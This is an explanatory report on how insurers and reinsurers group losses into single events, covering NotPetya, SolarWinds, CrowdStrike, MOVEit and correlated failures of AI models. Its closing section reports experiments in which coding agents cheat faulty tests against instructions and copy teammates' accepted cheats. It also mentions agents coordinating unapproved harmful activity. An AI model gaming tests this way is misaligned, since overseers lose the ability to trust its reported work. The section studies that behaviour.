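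The court relied on how insurers treat physical damage. If a storm tears the roof off a shop and closes it for three months, insurers treat the lost income as occurring when the storm damaged the roof. UnipolSai did not dispute the evidence of this practice, and the court saw no reason to treat a shop closed by an order differently.

UnipolSai was right that a business doesn't lose three months' income in a single day, but its approach would have been difficult to apply. 4 Pump Court, whose barristers represented UnipolSai, reports that the court considered business income too "lumpy" to divide neatly by the day, because costs and savings arise at irregular times. The court also thought that business interruption losses would rarely exceed £10m in a single week, so the treaty would hardly ever have paid for them.

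WRBC's treaties had hours clauses for accidents, construction and political violence, but none for cancelled conferences. That is one reason WRBC could group a cancellation in May 2021 with losses from March 2020. Its customers, unlike Covéa's policyholders, had not all suffered their losses on the same day, so a 168-hour limit might have left many later cancellations outside the main group.

Covéa benefited because the Government closed the nurseries all at once. The virus had spread gradually, but the resulting losses began on a single day. Covéa might have recovered much less if each nursery had closed only when infections reached its area.

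Suppose closures cost an insurer £72m, and its treaty pays losses above £10m per catastrophe, up to a limit that these losses don't reach. If every nursery closes on the same day, the treaty pays £62m. If instead a sixth of the losses begins in each of six successive weeks, and the treaty lets the insurer claim for consecutive 168-hour periods, each week's £12m of losses has its own £10m deductible. The treaty then pays £2m for each week, or £12m in total.

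## NotPetya and the definition of a cyber event

The nurseries Covéa insured all closed on one day because the Government ordered it. Malicious software can stop firms in dozens of countries just as suddenly, but without an official act to mark the start. Insurers learned this from NotPetya, data-destroying malware that Russian military intelligence released in June 2017.

The attackers targeted Ukraine. They broke into the company behind M.E.Doc, a program many firms there used for accounts and taxes, and sent out the malware through the program's updates. NotPetya then spread by itself, exploiting a flaw in Windows and collecting passwords from the machines it infected, so a multinational with a small office in Ukraine could lose computers on several continents. *The Risk of a Cyber Catastrophe*, a report by the insurance broker Gallagher, explains that the malware encrypted each computer's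 entire hard drive and then displayed a ransom demand with a fake payment address. The attackers had no way to collect the money and seem to have wanted only destruction.

NotPetya infected about 10,000 of the drug company Merck's computers within ninety seconds, and eventually more than 40,000, according to an American appeals court. *War, Terrorism, and Catastrophe in Cyber Insurance* (Bateman 2020) puts the worldwide damage at about $10bn, spread over hundreds of firms. Insurance covered only about $3bn of it, but even that surprised many insurers. They normally protect themselves against catastrophes by selling policies in different regions and industries, but this helped little against malware that spread across both. Bashe, a later industry scenario for a global malware attack, put the loss at up to $193bn.

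### The war exclusions in court

The two main lawsuits over NotPetya were about whether insurers had to pay at all, not how many events had occurred. Merck and the food company Mondelez had each suffered one attack on their own network. Their insurers relied on war exclusions, which remove cover for losses caused by war and similar acts.

Merck had dozens of policies, but those written for cyber risks had fairly low limits, so it turned to its property insurance, which covered up to $1.75bn. It claimed about $1.4bn, mostly for lost sales and interrupted drug production. Some insurers paid, but others cited a clause that excluded "hostile or warlike action" by a state or its agents, in peace or war. Bateman notes that war exclusions go back to the 1700s, but insurers had never before applied one to a cyberattack.

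A New Jersey judge ruled for Merck in December 2021. He thought Merck could reasonably have understood the exclusion to mean traditional warfare, because insurers knew that states carried out cyberattacks and had not changed the wording to include them. The state's appeals court upheld the ruling in May 2023. It held that the exclusion required military action, and that an attack on a company selling accounting software to civilian customers didn't qualify, even if a government was behind it. By then other insurers had settled, leaving eight with about $700m at stake. Those eight settled on confidential terms in January 2024, shortly before the state's highest court was due to hear their appeal.

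Mondelez lost the use of 1,700 servers and 24,000 laptops and claimed more than $100m from its insurer, Zurich. The case reached trial in Illinois in October 2022 but settled before a verdict.

Bateman warned in 2020 that these cases might not produce binding precedents soon. One case did set a binding precedent, but only in New Jersey and only on wording that insurers were already replacing. Neither case helped an insurer that had paid many NotPetya claims and wanted to combine them under its reinsurance.

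### Silent cover and state-backed attacks

Merck's claim alarmed insurers partly because Merck made it under its property policies. Many such policies neither explicitly covered nor excluded cyber losses, which insurers call "silent cyber". An insurer that sold such a policy may owe large sums for a risk it never priced, and the customer can't be sure of being paid.

Britain's insurance regulator told insurers to deal with the problem in July 2017, a few days after NotPetya. In 2019 Lloyd's required all policies to either include or exclude cyber losses, starting with property damage policies from January 2020. Gallagher reports that much of the insurance market's exposure to NotPetya was silent, and that insurers would now exclude a similar attack from those policies. But after a worldwide computer outage in 2024, Claims Journal's *Trigger Warning* reported that the broker Guy Carpenter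 had warned that insurers without explicit exclusions could still face claims for property damage or injury.

Removing silent cover left open how specialist cyber policies should treat attacks by states. From 31 March 2023, Lloyd's required these policies to exclude state-backed attacks that significantly impair a country's security or ability to function. Insurers can choose among different types of clause. In *State backed cyber attack wordings*, Lloyd's told the firms that run its syndicates to report twice a year which clauses they use, so that it can track the exposure to each type.

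The outcome of a claim like Merck's could depend on which exclusion clause the policy uses. NotPetya disrupted banks, ministries and transport in Ukraine, so it might well have impaired that country's ability to function. If it did, some of the market's model clauses would exclude losses everywhere. At least one version does not apply to computers outside the impaired country, so most of Merck's claim would not be excluded.

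All these clauses still depend on knowing who was responsible. The American and British governments didn't publicly blame Russia for NotPetya until February 2018, nearly eight months after the attack. A policyholder whose factories have stopped can't wait that long to find out whether it has cover.

Bateman's main objection is that war exclusions are a poor way of limiting catastrophic losses. An accident or a criminal gang can do as much damage as a state, and a state can attack a single firm without threatening any insurer's solvency. He proposed two separate exclusions. One would apply to cyber catastrophes according to the scale and nature of the losses, whoever caused them. A narrower one would apply to cyber losses connected to physical war, for example by excluding losses in areas of heavy fighting.

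An exclusion based on scale better matches what insurers fear, but it needs an aggregation rule. Nobody can tell whether losses are catastrophic until they decide which ones to add together.

### The parts of a definition

In November 2024, Lloyd's and the Association of British Insurers (ABI) published a framework for defining a major cyber event. It lists components that insurers can use in their own definitions: attribution, cause, footprint, duration, spreading mechanism, motive and loss. It does not offer a standard definition, and Mervyn Skeet, the ABI's director of general insurance policy, said there was not yet enough historical evidence to build one.

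NotPetya is attributed to Russian military intelligence, and the motive was to do damage, mainly in Ukraine. The cause was the tampered software update, and the spreading mechanism was the malware's ability to copy itself across networks. The footprint was the firms and countries affected. Duration could mean the minutes the malware took to spread through a network or the weeks firms spent rebuilding their systems, so a contract has to specify which. The loss was the $10bn.

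Cause and spreading mechanism matter most for grouping losses, since they connect one firm's loss to another's. Footprint and loss are useful for deciding whether an event is big enough to count as major, but they can't separate two attacks that happen in the same week. Attribution and motive resemble the part of the unities test that deals with the intentions of the people responsible. They take the longest to establish and have no obvious use when the cause is an accident.

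According to the framework, no court had yet ruled on how to aggregate cyber losses, and that still seems to be the case. Arbitrators may have decided the question in private, as they did for years after September 11, but insurers drafting new contracts can't rely on awards they haven't seen.

### One poisoned update, sixty break-ins

Gallagher describes two broad types of wording in cyber reinsurance. Treaties link losses to "a common originating cause, or a series of related acts or incidents", but some reinsurers want narrower terms that pay only for named perils. Parties can also use the plain word "event", as many older treaties do.

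These wordings should all give the same answer for NotPetya, provided the named perils include malware that spreads automatically. They give different answers when an attack begins in one place but the attackers must break into each victim separately, as in the 2020 attack on the software company SolarWinds. Up to 18,000 customers installed an update containing a back door, a hidden way into a system. The attackers then chose about a hundred companies and nine American government agencies and broke into them by hand. Most of the other customers suffered no intrusion.

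Suppose attackers break into 60 of an insurer's policyholders this way over five months. Each policyholder loses $5m, and the policies pay the full $300m. The insurer has the treaty from the earlier example, which pays up to $200m of losses above the first $50m for each event.

If the treaty groups losses by originating cause, the poisoned update is a good candidate for that cause, and the treaty pays its full $200m. The court grouped the Port of Sunderland losses under the port's poor security, even though the thieves probably had nothing to do with each other. The case for grouping is stronger here because one group of attackers planted the back door and used it every time.

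The word "event" makes the insurer's case harder. Planting the back door could be an event, because it happened at a particular time and place and before any of the losses. The insurer would have to show that the planting was a significant cause of each loss. The insurer could cite *Sky*, where one decision was the event that led to later damage in many places. The reinsurer would reply that the back door harmed nobody until someone decided to use it, and that each break-in could have failed without affecting the others. The arbitrators in *Aioi* treated the September 11 hijackings as separate events for much the same reason.

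The reinsurer probably has the better argument. Thousands of firms had the back door and lost little or nothing, which suggests that the break-ins caused the losses. If each break-in is a separate event, each loss is only a tenth of the deductible and the treaty pays nothing.

A treaty with a "series of related acts" falls somewhere in between. The break-ins look related, since the same people used the same method for the same purpose. But the banks in *Lloyds TSB* lost when they relied on a similar phrase, because Lord Hoffmann thought the acts in a series had to combine to produce each claim. An insurer that wants to group separate break-ins would be wise to define "related".

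With named perils, the answer depends on the list.

| Treaty wording | How it applies to the 60 losses | Treaty pays |
|---|---|---|
| Originating cause | The poisoned update unites them | $200m |
| Event, if the update is a significant cause | The update unites them | $200m |
| Event, if it is not | Each break-in is separate | $0 |
| Named perils, including an attack through a software supplier | The listed peril unites them | $200m |
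| Named perils, limited to self-spreading malware and cloud outages | No listed peril has occurred | $0 |

A list is the easiest wording to apply and price, but it fails when something new happens. Gallagher expects that a cyber catastrophe will most likely start with an accident or an unintended consequence, perhaps of a kind the industry has never seen, so it wants definitions broad enough to cover every type of cyber peril. Gallagher is a broker that arranges reinsurance for insurers, which gives it a commercial reason to prefer broad cover, but its reasoning seems sound. A reinsurer might object that it can't price a kind of accident nobody has imagined.

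### Windows of 60, 90 and 120 days

A wide unifying factor can keep an event open for a long time. Attackers might use the same back door for years, and the reinsurer would not know when its exposure had ended. Gallagher says parties may add a time limit, depending on how broad the rest of the definition is. Common limits in cyber treaties are 60, 90 and 120 days. These are much longer than the 168 hours Covéa's treaty allowed for perils it did not list, partly because intruders can stay hidden for weeks.

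To see how the window affects the payout, suppose that 20 of the 60 break-ins happen in days 1 to 60, 14 in days 61 to 90, 16 in days 91 to 120, and 10 in days 121 to 150. The treaty groups losses by originating cause and counts each break-in on the day it happens. The limit is not reinstated.

| Window | Loss in the first window | Treaty pays for the first window | Treaty pays if the insurer may claim for later windows too |
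|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | $100m | $50m | $150m |
| 90 days | $170m | $120m | $200m |
| 120 days | $250m | $200m | $200m |
| No limit | $300m | $200m | $200m |

Lengthening the window from 60 to 120 days is worth $150m to the insurer if it can claim for only one window. If it can claim for consecutive windows, the difference falls to $50m, but the insurer bears another deductible for each additional window.

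The date assigned to each loss can matter as much as the length of the window. Suppose all 60 firms installed the update in the same week. Even a 60-day window would include every loss if losses were dated by installation. It might include only a few if they were dated by when each firm discovered the break-in, because some firms find intruders much faster than others. Under the Covéa approach, the date could be the day of the installation or the day of the break-in, and either is far harder to prove than the day a nursery closed. The parties should therefore specify which date they mean.

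### CrowdStrike and the Amazon outage

The CrowdStrike outage is fairly easy to count. On 19 July 2024 the security company released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and it withdrew the update after 78 minutes. The outage should be a single event under either a cause wording or an event wording, because one company made one mistake at an identifiable time and the computers failed without anybody making further choices. The computers were all over the world, which weakens the case for unity of place, but the release itself happened in one place.

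A named-peril treaty that lists only attacks might still not pay. According to Claims Journal, the broker Aon expected the outage to draw attention to whether reinsurance contracts and catastrophe bonds cover non-malicious events, and whether the outage was large enough to trigger them.

Parametrix, which measures the risk of technology outages, estimated that the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, lost $5.4bn, and that insurers would pay only $0.54bn to $1.08bn of that, or 10% to 20%. Allianz Commercial (2026) still cites those figures.

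Waiting periods are one reason for the gap. A cyber policy typically starts paying for lost income only after systems have been down for a number of hours. Guy Carpenter gave 4 to 12 hours as the most common range, while Aon gave 8 to 12, with some policies as high as a full day. If a firm with an eight-hour waiting period restores its computers after seven hours, it has no claim, and its loss never reaches the reinsurance treaty. Delta Air Lines took several days to recover and reported about $380m in lost revenue and $170m in extra costs. A reinsurer might blame part of that loss on Delta's own systems, but the update would probably remain a significant cause.

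After the CrowdStrike outage, Moody's, a credit-rating and risk-modelling company, noted that many insurers require their customers to install the type of security software that CrowdStrike sells, so firms that used CrowdStrike were more likely than others to have cyber insurance. The requirement made each policy safer but increased the insurers' accumulation, meaning their exposure to many claims from a single event.

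The outage at Amazon Web Services on 20 October 2025 was also an accident. Amazon provides about a third of the world's cloud computing, according to ICAEW's *Can you operate without your IT*. The outage began in a group of data centres on the US East Coast, with a fault in the domain name system (the internet's directory) used by one of Amazon's database services. SCL's *The Cybersecurity Trace Brief* describes how the fault spread through other Amazon services, causing failures for hours.

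The AWS outage also looks like one event, caused by a single technical fault. Insurance Post's *CyberCube expects AWS outage to have ‘moderate’ insurance impact* reports that the modelling company CyberCube estimated the insured loss at $38m to $581m and expected it to fall near the bottom of that range. The top figure is about fifteen times the bottom one, even though there was little doubt about what had happened or when.

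Microsoft also had a major outage later that month. Actuarial Review's *Amazon AWS and Microsoft AFD Outages* treats both outages as cyber events recorded by PCS, a service that tracks insured losses across the industry. An insurer would struggle to combine them because unrelated mistakes at different companies caused them, even though they came close together and had similar effects. The insurer would need to rely on a shared cause such as "dependence on cloud computing", which is probably too general to be an originating cause.

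Some insurers also use event definitions to reduce what they pay their own customers. Gallagher gives the example of a policy whose $10m limit falls to $2m if a cloud outage lasts more than three days or a new strain of malware spreads widely. One of its consultants justifies the lower limit by saying that a firm caught in a widespread event usually suffers less than one that attackers have targeted. A customer with this policy would still want its loss to count as an isolated incident, while its insurer would want the loss to count as part of a catastrophe, both to pay less under the policy and to combine it with other losses under its reinsurance treaty.

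### MOVEit and Log4j

MOVEit is a program that organisations use to transfer files. In late May 2023 a criminal gang called Clop used a previously unknown flaw in it to steal data from many servers, and threatened to publish the data. The security company Emsisoft eventually counted more than 2,700 affected organisations and about 95 million people whose data was exposed.

A cause wording should group these losses, since one gang exploited one flaw in one campaign. An event wording has a fair chance of grouping them too, because most of the thefts took place within days and used the same automated technique. In that respect they resemble the explosions at Dawson's Field more than the SolarWinds break-ins. The reinsurer could still argue that Clop attacked each server separately. The flaw, which had existed for some time, was a state of affairs rather than an event.

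Some organisations that had never used MOVEit also lost data in the attack because a supplier used it. In Britain, the attack hit the payroll company Zellis and employers that used it, including the BBC and British Airways. One theft from one server could therefore produce claims under several firms' policies. Even if a reinsurer persuaded arbitrators to treat each server as a separate event, it would have to accept that claims arising from the same server counted as one event.

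Log4j is the hardest of these incidents to group. It is a free tool for recording what a program does, and developers have built it into software worldwide. In late 2021, researchers disclosed flaws that could let an attacker take over a server running it. Gallagher reports potentially millions of attempted attacks, but developers produced fixes quickly, and the mass breaches many experts feared had not happened by the time Gallagher wrote.

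If they had, the attackers would have been unrelated gangs and governments, with different methods and aims, acting over months or years. An insurer could hardly have combined their attacks into one event under an event wording. It might have argued that the event was the public disclosure of the flaws, which happened at a particular time. But the disclosure also prompted firms to protect themselves, and an attacker who used it still had to choose a victim.

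The insurer has a better case under the originating cause wording, because a flaw in widely used software can be a continuing state of affairs. The Sunderland case is again the nearest precedent, but it involved poor security at one port, whereas each firm running Log4j decided for itself how soon to install the fix. A reinsurer could argue that a firm attacked after eighteen months had suffered from its own neglect, much as Phillips found three causes in *Cox* when three underwriters had made the same mistake. The insurer's case would be strongest for attacks in the first days, before firms could reasonably have protected themselves. A 60-day window would roughly separate those attacks from later ones, without anyone having to investigate each firm's diligence.

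### When a cyber catastrophe bond pays

Insurers can also pass cyber risk to investors through catastrophe bonds. Investors put up money at the start and receive interest. If a qualifying event occurs during the bond's term, the insurer keeps some or all of the money. Otherwise the investors get it back.

The insurer Beazley launched one of the first cyber catastrophe bonds in January 2023. It was worth $45m and gave Beazley one year of protection. According to Gallagher, whose securities arm arranged the bond, it covered all cyber perils and would pay if Beazley's losses from a single event exceeded $300m. No earlier event had cost Beazley that much.

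The CrowdStrike outage shows how high this $300m threshold is. It equals 28% to 56% of the insured loss that Parametrix estimated for the Fortune 500, so Beazley would have needed an unusually large share of the market to reach it.

A threshold this high also gives the insurer a strong reason to want losses grouped into one event. If an attack costs Beazley $400m and counts as one event, its losses exceed the threshold by $100m and investors lose the full $45m, but they lose nothing if the same losses count as two events of $200m each. Investors might therefore prefer a definition limited to named perils, whereas Beazley obtained cover for all perils.

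Beazley's bond pays out based on Beazley's own losses. Other catastrophe bonds pay when an event's losses across the whole industry pass a set figure, so an outside organisation has to decide which losses belong to the event. Investors then don't have to rely on the insurer's accounts, but an insurer with a huge loss may receive no payout if the organisation considers the event too small or divides it in two.

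### How the Cyber Monitoring Centre classifies events

Britain has had an independent body for classifying cyber events since 2025, when the non-profit Cyber Monitoring Centre launched. According to SCL's *Cybersecurity Monitoring Centre*, one of the Centre's main goals is to give the insurance market a consistent way to define systemic cyber events. The Centre rates these events from 1 to 5, starting at £100m of financial damage.

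A committee of experts places each event on a grid according to its cost and the number of organisations affected. IT Brew's *UK's CMC to rank cyber incident severity* (2025) explains that an organisation counts if the event costs its British operations at least £1,000. This cost includes lost business, incident response and ransom payments, but not regulatory fines. Category 5 requires more than £5bn of damage and more than 136,000 affected organisations.

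The Centre's first live decision was to treat attacks on two British retailers as one event. In April 2025, attackers disrupted Marks & Spencer and the Co-op and stole customer data. Infosecurity Magazine's *M&S and Co-op Hacks Classified as Single Cyber Event* reports that the Centre combined the attacks because one group was probably responsible, the companies disclosed them at about the same time, and the techniques were similar. CIR Magazine's *CMC assesses M&S-Co-op attack as Category 2* reports an estimated cost of £270m to £440m.

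These reasons resemble the unities test, but an English court might not have reached the same result. The attackers broke into two companies separately, and either attack could have succeeded without the other, like the hijackings in *Aioi*. Similarity was also not enough to combine the claims in *Woodman*. A treaty that groups losses by originating cause might combine the two attacks because both were part of the gang's campaign, but one that groups losses by event probably would not.

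The same group had claimed responsibility for an attack on a third retailer, Harrods, at about the same time, but the Centre left it out because too little was known about its cause and impact. That is sensible for a public rating, but it would be odd in a contract, where a loss would fall outside the event merely because the victim had disclosed so little.

The second decision concerned Jaguar Land Rover, which shut down its systems after an attack in late August 2025 and stopped making cars for about five weeks. The Cyber Monitoring Centre (2025) rated the incident a Category 3 systemic event. It estimated that the incident cost Britain £1.9bn, within a range of £1.6bn to £2.1bn, and affected more than 5,000 organisations. The halt alone cost the carmaker about £108m a week in lost profit and fixed costs. Nearly a thousand direct suppliers, and thousands more that sold to them, lost orders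 while the factories were closed.

The attackers had broken into only one company. The Centre contrasted this with WannaCry, a self-spreading attack from 2017, and with the CrowdStrike outage, which disrupted thousands of firms at once. Insurance Day's *Cyber Monitoring Centre launches categorisation system* reports that the Centre would also have put CrowdStrike in Category 3. An insurer could therefore face thousands of claims from one Category 3 event and only a handful from another. CrowdStrike produced claims from many policyholders whose own computers had failed. Most of the firms hurt by the Jaguar Land Rover attack had working computers but lost business because a customer had stopped buying, and many cyber policies don't cover that loss.

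The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Category Three Cyber Hurricane* nevertheless proposes using the categories in contracts, either to exclude the largest events or to trigger reinsurance. Insurers and reinsurers would avoid some arguments about what happened and have an answer within weeks instead of years. However, the categories measure economic damage in Britain, so they would suit an insurer with mostly British customers much better than one that covers multinationals. A lot of money could also depend on the Centre's estimate. The whole range for Jaguar Land Rover fell within Category 3, which runs from £1bn to £5bn, but a range of £0.9bn to £1.4bn would cross the category's lower limit.

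RUSI's *Cyber Monitoring Centre* confirms that the Centre completed two assessments in 2025. In July 2026, the Centre and Parametrix published a study of hypothetical outages. Its central estimate, according to Computer Weekly, is that British firms would lose between £650m and £1bn in direct revenue if a major Amazon or Microsoft cloud region serving them failed for 24 hours. On those losses alone, such an outage would generally fall just short of Category 3, and its rating would depend on how much damage the Centre found among the firms' customers and suppliers.

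## Why AI failures can hit many firms at once

In a cloud outage, many firms lose money at the same time because they rent computers from the same company. Many firms now depend on AI in a similar way. A few companies build foundation models, which are general-purpose AI models that other firms use in their products and services. The company that supplies a model is its provider, and a firm that uses it in its business is a deployer. If a model fails, its deployers may suffer correlated losses, which are losses that happen together more often than they would by chance.

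An outage is only one way for this to happen, and the table lists five. The timings are estimates based on how each failure works, not on claims data.

| Route | What the firms share | When losses appear |
|---|---|---|
| Outage at a provider | A service they all rely on | Within minutes or hours, and mostly together |
| Faulty model update | A new version of a model | From the day each firm adopts it, though firms may take weeks to notice |
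| Flaw present since release | The model itself | Over months or years, with a rush of claims if somebody publicises the flaw |
| Similar errors in different providers' models | Training data, design or ways of reaching decisions | Gradually, through complaints, regulators and lawsuits |
| Harmful behaviour that spreads between agents | A channel such as a code repository or a common memory | As fast as the agents read one another's work |

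An outage stops the service, but in the other four cases the AI keeps working and does something wrong. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an update that makes a model start inventing answers to one type of question. A deployer whose customers never ask that type of question would lose nothing, while another might give out wrong answers for weeks. Asia Insurance Review reports that the reinsurance broker Lockton Re and the AI insurance specialist Armilla have raised a similar worry about training data. If somebody has tampered with the data used to train a popular model, every firm that adopts the model takes on the same flaw.

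The damage also depends on what a deployer lets the AI do. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) distinguishes between systems that produce information for people to review and systems that can start transactions or change records. A bad recommendation costs little if an employee catches it, but an agent (an AI system that plans and carries out tasks with little supervision) might pay hundreds of wrong refunds before anybody checks.

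Insurance Business' *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures* reports that contracts often limit the provider's liability, which leaves deployers to bear losses that might otherwise fall mainly on the provider and its insurers. Hundreds of firms may then claim on their own policies, and an insurer that covers many of them has to pay those claims at about the same time.

### Three providers behind most deployments

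More than 80% of AI deployments depend on three providers, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report whose contributors include insurers, brokers and AI researchers. Suppose an insurer has 600 customers that are typical of the market, with one AI product each. If the three providers had equal shares, about 160 customers would depend on each provider. If the shares were unequal, more would depend on the largest.

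Market share is only a rough guide to losses. An afternoon without AI may barely affect a firm that uses it to summarise emails, but could stop trading at a firm that uses it to take orders.

Insurers may also struggle to find out which model a customer depends on, because products from different suppliers can use the same one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that when a model from Google and one from a company called Writer both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. An insurer that relied on the suppliers' names would have counted them as separate risks.

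### Different providers, similar mistakes

An insurer might still face correlated losses even if it made sure its customers used different providers. In November 2026 the insurer Zurich and the University of St. Gallen published a report that, as described in *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* (Cueto, 2026), distinguishes concentration from correlation. Concentration means that firms depend on the same provider, model or infrastructure. Correlation means that separate systems fail in similar ways because they have similar data, design or decision logic. Correlation is harder to see because there may be no outage.

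The report also sorts AI risks into four zones by how well people understand them and how widely losses could spread. An outage at a shared provider fits the second zone, which covers risks with identifiable causes that can affect many companies. Similar errors in separate models could fall in the third zone, where it is unclear who is liable or how the AI reached its decision, or in the fourth, which covers systemic risks whose scale and causes hardly anyone can determine in advance.

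These findings come from 50 interviews, 36 with Zurich executives and 14 with outside specialists. They are good evidence of what insurers worry about, but Business Quarter notes that the study didn't measure how often such failures happen or what they cost.

Kim and colleagues measured how often AI models make the same mistakes on test questions, using answers from two public leaderboards. On one, 71 models had answered the same 14,042 multiple-choice questions, which each had three wrong options. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. On the other leaderboard, which had 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

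On the first leaderboard, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only about two percentage points more often than comparable models from different companies. Accuracy had a much larger effect. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on wrong answers over 13 points more often than two models of average accuracy. On the second leaderboard, the two effects were closer in size. If the pattern holds for newer models, firms that buy the best ones available will tend to make the same mistakes.

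The researchers also simulated a job market in which twenty firms each picked a model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms' choices had been unrelated, the share would have been 0.75 to the twentieth power, or about 0.3%. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, so not every shared rejection was a mistake. But if the models shared a bias, twenty employers could face discrimination claims from the same people.

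*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even more agreement. Models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Asking several models and taking the majority answer, as a cautious deployer might, did not help here. A vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone, even though at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions.

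AI models also tend to make similar errors when forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, where 1 would be a perfect match. The usual range among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3, but that figure comes from earlier research, and GPT-4o is now an old model.

### Are the models alike, or the questions hard?

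Some of this agreement may have little to do with the models. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, point out that models can fail together because some questions are harder than others. Suppose two models each get 10% of questions wrong. If their errors are unrelated and all the questions are equally hard, both will be wrong on 1% of them. Now suppose a fifth of the questions are hard, and each model gets half of those wrong and all the others right. Each is still wrong on 10% of questions, but both are now wrong on 5%, even though their errors on the hard questions are unrelated.

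Jo and colleagues adjusted for question difficulty in data from 72 models on one of the leaderboards that Kim's team had used. Much of the apparent correlation disappeared, and some correlations became slightly negative.

But researchers have to estimate a question's difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model in the sample has the same blind spot, the questions it affects look hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models' errors seemed unrelated. As they added models from other companies, the correlation between the OpenAI models' errors began to show. They could not tell whether errors across the full set of 72 models had little correlation or the models were too similar to reveal it.

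Why AI systems fail together matters less to an insurer than to a computer scientist. If 600 deployers' systems misread the same regulation, the claims will be correlated whether the models are alike or the regulation is badly written. The cause matters more when the insurer looks for a remedy, because switching providers helps only if the models are at fault.

Choosing models that differ from one another can slightly reduce shared errors. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts. They measured how differently each pair of models wrote by compressing their answers together, since texts with common patterns compress better together. On all ten sets of test questions, pairs that wrote more differently tended to give the same wrong answer less often, although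 the link was modest. Groups of five models chosen for this variety gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers in a majority vote than other groups of similar ability.

An insurer could use a test like this to check whether its customers' AI systems differ as much as their suppliers' names suggest, but Tieman and Markou have not yet tried it on agents.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents often work in teams and build on one another's output, so one agent's bad behaviour can spread to others. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Vaid preregistered each experiment, fixing its design and analysis before running it.

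Each agent received a programming problem and instructions not to cheat. The problem came with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. An honest agent could submit a correct program that failed the test, or report the fault. An agent could cheat by, for example, writing a program that recognised the test and returned the answer needed to pass it.

In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. In teams, agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record showed that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of agents that saw only honest work.

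Rejecting the cheat reduced cheating but did not stop it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. In new teams, a third of the agents cheated in the first round, when the record was empty and no one had planted a cheat. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions stating that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests.

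Vaid tested how cheating spreads by planting one cheating agent in each of several networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When honest agents posted warnings, the share reached only 12%.

The cheating didn't always carry over to new problems. When the agents in these networks moved on to a second problem, none of them cheated. In another experiment, agents took on a new problem within the same conversation. Among those that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. Most of that gap disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

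One accepted shortcut could plausibly spoil the work of all the agents in a firm. The experiments are weaker evidence of harm across many firms, because companies don't normally let one another's agents read their internal records. To spread that far, the behaviour would need a channel between firms, such as a public code repository or a contractor whose agents serve many clients.

The results also depended on the model. Most of the agents ran on a single OpenAI model, and every task was a programming problem. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it could see an accepted cheat, so mixing models might slow the spread. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which suggests an insurer can't assume one company's models are always safer.

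AI agents have already misbehaved together outside experiments. Tieman and Markou mention a 2026 hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, in which hundreds of agents coordinated on harmful activity that no operator had approved. Few refused. The agents may have copied one another, or behaved alike because they were nearly identical.

### Is this different from a hurricane?

Insurers have long dealt with losses that arrive together, but Leung and colleagues think that dependence on a few foundation models adds something new. They argue that hurricanes, pandemics and power cuts have an outside trigger, such as a named storm, and do damage in proportion to something people can measure. A failing model has no outside trigger and no obvious scale of severity, yet it simultaneously affects every firm that deployed it. They add that the largest possible loss has no clear bound,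 because the number of firms exposed is large and growing.

The claim about triggers is the weakest part. A power cut can start with a mistake inside the power company, and to a deployer, a provider's mistake is as much an outside event as a storm is. Leung and colleagues rely on this when they say that such failures raise little moral hazard (the danger that people with insurance take less care), because deployers don't control the provider. But many AI failures, unlike hurricanes, have no public start, because the provider may not know that its model has a flaw.

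Hours of downtime are a reasonably good measure of how severe an outage is, and the main providers publish records of their downtime. Severity is much harder to measure when a model gives slightly bad advice, because the same advice might do no harm to one firm but lead another to lose its largest client.

Not every failure would affect all deployers at once, though an outage might come close. A faulty update would do no harm to a firm that still ran the old version, and less to one whose employees checked the answers. Hurricane damage is uneven too, since a storm can cross a whole coast and wreck only some of the houses.

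If an insurer's policies have annual limits, it can add them up to find the most it could lose. That total may be more than it could pay, but so may the losses from an earthquake under a large city. Silent cover makes the total harder to calculate. Trout and colleagues say that most of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in existing policies, especially cyber and liability policies, that insurers haven't priced for AI. An insurer may therefore not know which limits to include.

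The report by Lockton Re and Armilla gives another reason to treat AI differently: spreading coverage across places and industries doesn't help if firms in all of them use the same model. But the NotPetya cyberattack had already shown that this kind of diversification can fail. Zurich's *How to navigate a safe AI transformation* takes a middle position, arguing that new technologies rarely create entirely new risks but amplify old ones and add exposures that are harder to measure.

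The best evidence that AI failures pose a new kind of risk is probably that different providers' models make similar mistakes. A firm could avoid the direct effects of the CrowdStrike outage by buying its security software from another company. Choosing another provider protects a firm much less if rival AI models give the same wrong answers.

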